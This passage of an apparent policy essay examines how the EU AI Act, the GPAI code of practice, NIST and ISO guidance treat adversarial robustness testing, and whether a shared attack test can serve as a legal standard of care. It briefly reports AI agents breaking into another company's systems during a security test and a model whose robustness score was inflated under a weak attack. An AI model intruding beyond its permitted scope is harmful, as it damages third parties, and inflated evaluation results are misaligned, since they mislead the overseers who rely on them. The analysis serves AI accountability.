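Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act considers a *systemic risk*. Their providers must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider whose model does badly in the tests has still complied with the duty to test, although it must then address the risks that the tests revealed.

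These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026). The Commission can evaluate the models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The arrangement therefore meets every element of Bovens's definition, and would do so even if the provider's tests produced no score.

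Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), its eighth commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even a carefully measured jailbreak success rate does not show who was responsible for a risk, but if a test exposes a serious weakness, a regulator can use the allocation to find out who owned that risk and ask whether they had the means to deal with it.

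The disputes of 2026 suggest that regulators care more about safeguards and containment than about robustness figures. California has sued OpenAI over a security test in which its agents broke into another company's systems, and the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. From what has been reported, no robustness figure appears to have played a part in either case.

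### Guidance from NIST and ISO

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) imposes no comparable duty. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning is a taxonomy. It names types of attack and mitigation, and sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Talluri calls it authoritative. It gives the parties to a dispute shared definitions of terms such as "evasion" and "prompt injection", but sets no limit on how much evasion is acceptable.

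NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, organises a company's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Companies use it voluntarily and decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate. The framework lists "secure and resilient" and "accountable and transparent" as different characteristics of trustworthy AI, so it doesn't support treating one as a measure of the other.

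Software can make the connection between robustness and accountability look closer than it is. Talluri's Auto-ART maps its test results to the NIST framework and the AI Act. This may save a compliance department a good deal of work, and it shows which provision a result is relevant to. But a robust accuracy listed next to Article 15 does not show that a system complies with it, because the article contains no figure to compare the result with.

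The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which Europe's standards bodies adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), gives background on existing assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, the techniques used for the proofs in the verification competition. According to the scope note in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage these methods. A company following it could prove a well-chosen property or a trivial one. ISO doesn't inspect the result, so someone else has to require the proof and check it.

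| Rule or guidance | Robustness metric | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None yet | An "appropriate" level | The provider or an outside body, then national authorities |
| Draft cybersecurity standard | Provider's tests against relevant attacks | Acceptance criteria, with justified alternatives allowed | As for Article 15 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art protocols, none named | None | The Commission |
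| NIST taxonomy and risk framework | None | None | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Describes methods | None | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it |

### A shared test as a standard of care

A lawyer might find this less troubling than a measurement theorist would, because courts have always judged conduct against imperfect standards. A shared test gives courts a standard to hold a company to, and it need not measure security, let alone trustworthiness, particularly well. If competent developers routinely run a set of attacks before releasing a model, a developer who ran none would have to explain why. Without a shared test, each side would hire an expert to argue that its own choice of attack was the reasonable one, and a patient could rarely afford to win that argument.

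This argument is strong. AutoAttack, used as a common test, exposed dozens of exaggerated robustness scores. However, standards of care do not guarantee accountability on their own.

Under the EU's rules, meeting a harmonised standard moves the burden of proof to the authorities, and the European Commission tells providers that the standards will "reduce the risk of legal challenges". This is a fair reward for a careful company, but it could also protect a developer whose model is not robust. Suppose a robustness standard had required only Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a respectable attack. The network with the replacement training loss would have passed with 89.5%, although its true robust accuracy was zero. Its developer would have been presumed compliant, and an authority would have had to find the better attack to show otherwise.

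A standard can reduce this danger by requiring adaptive attacks and repeated testing in addition to a fixed set of attacks. The draft cybersecurity standard's provisions on attack selection and retesting are a step in that direction. But standards still develop slowly. Researchers have broken some defences within months of publication, whereas the European project on robustness began six years after Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020.

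Courts need not accept an industry's usual precautions as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could reason the same way about a developer who ran the customary attacks but ignored a published one that would have broken the model in an afternoon.

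The case for a shared test therefore supports a duty to test competently, record the threat model, disclose the results to those who rely on the model, and act on them. It supports a required score much less strongly, because careful and careless conduct can produce the same score. If two suppliers' tumour detectors both had a robust accuracy of 75%, a court that compared only the scores would have to treat the suppliers alike. Yet one might tell hospitals which attacks succeeded, have a doctor review every scan, and name the manager who approved the release, while the other put the figure in an appendix and sold its detector as a replacement for the doctor.
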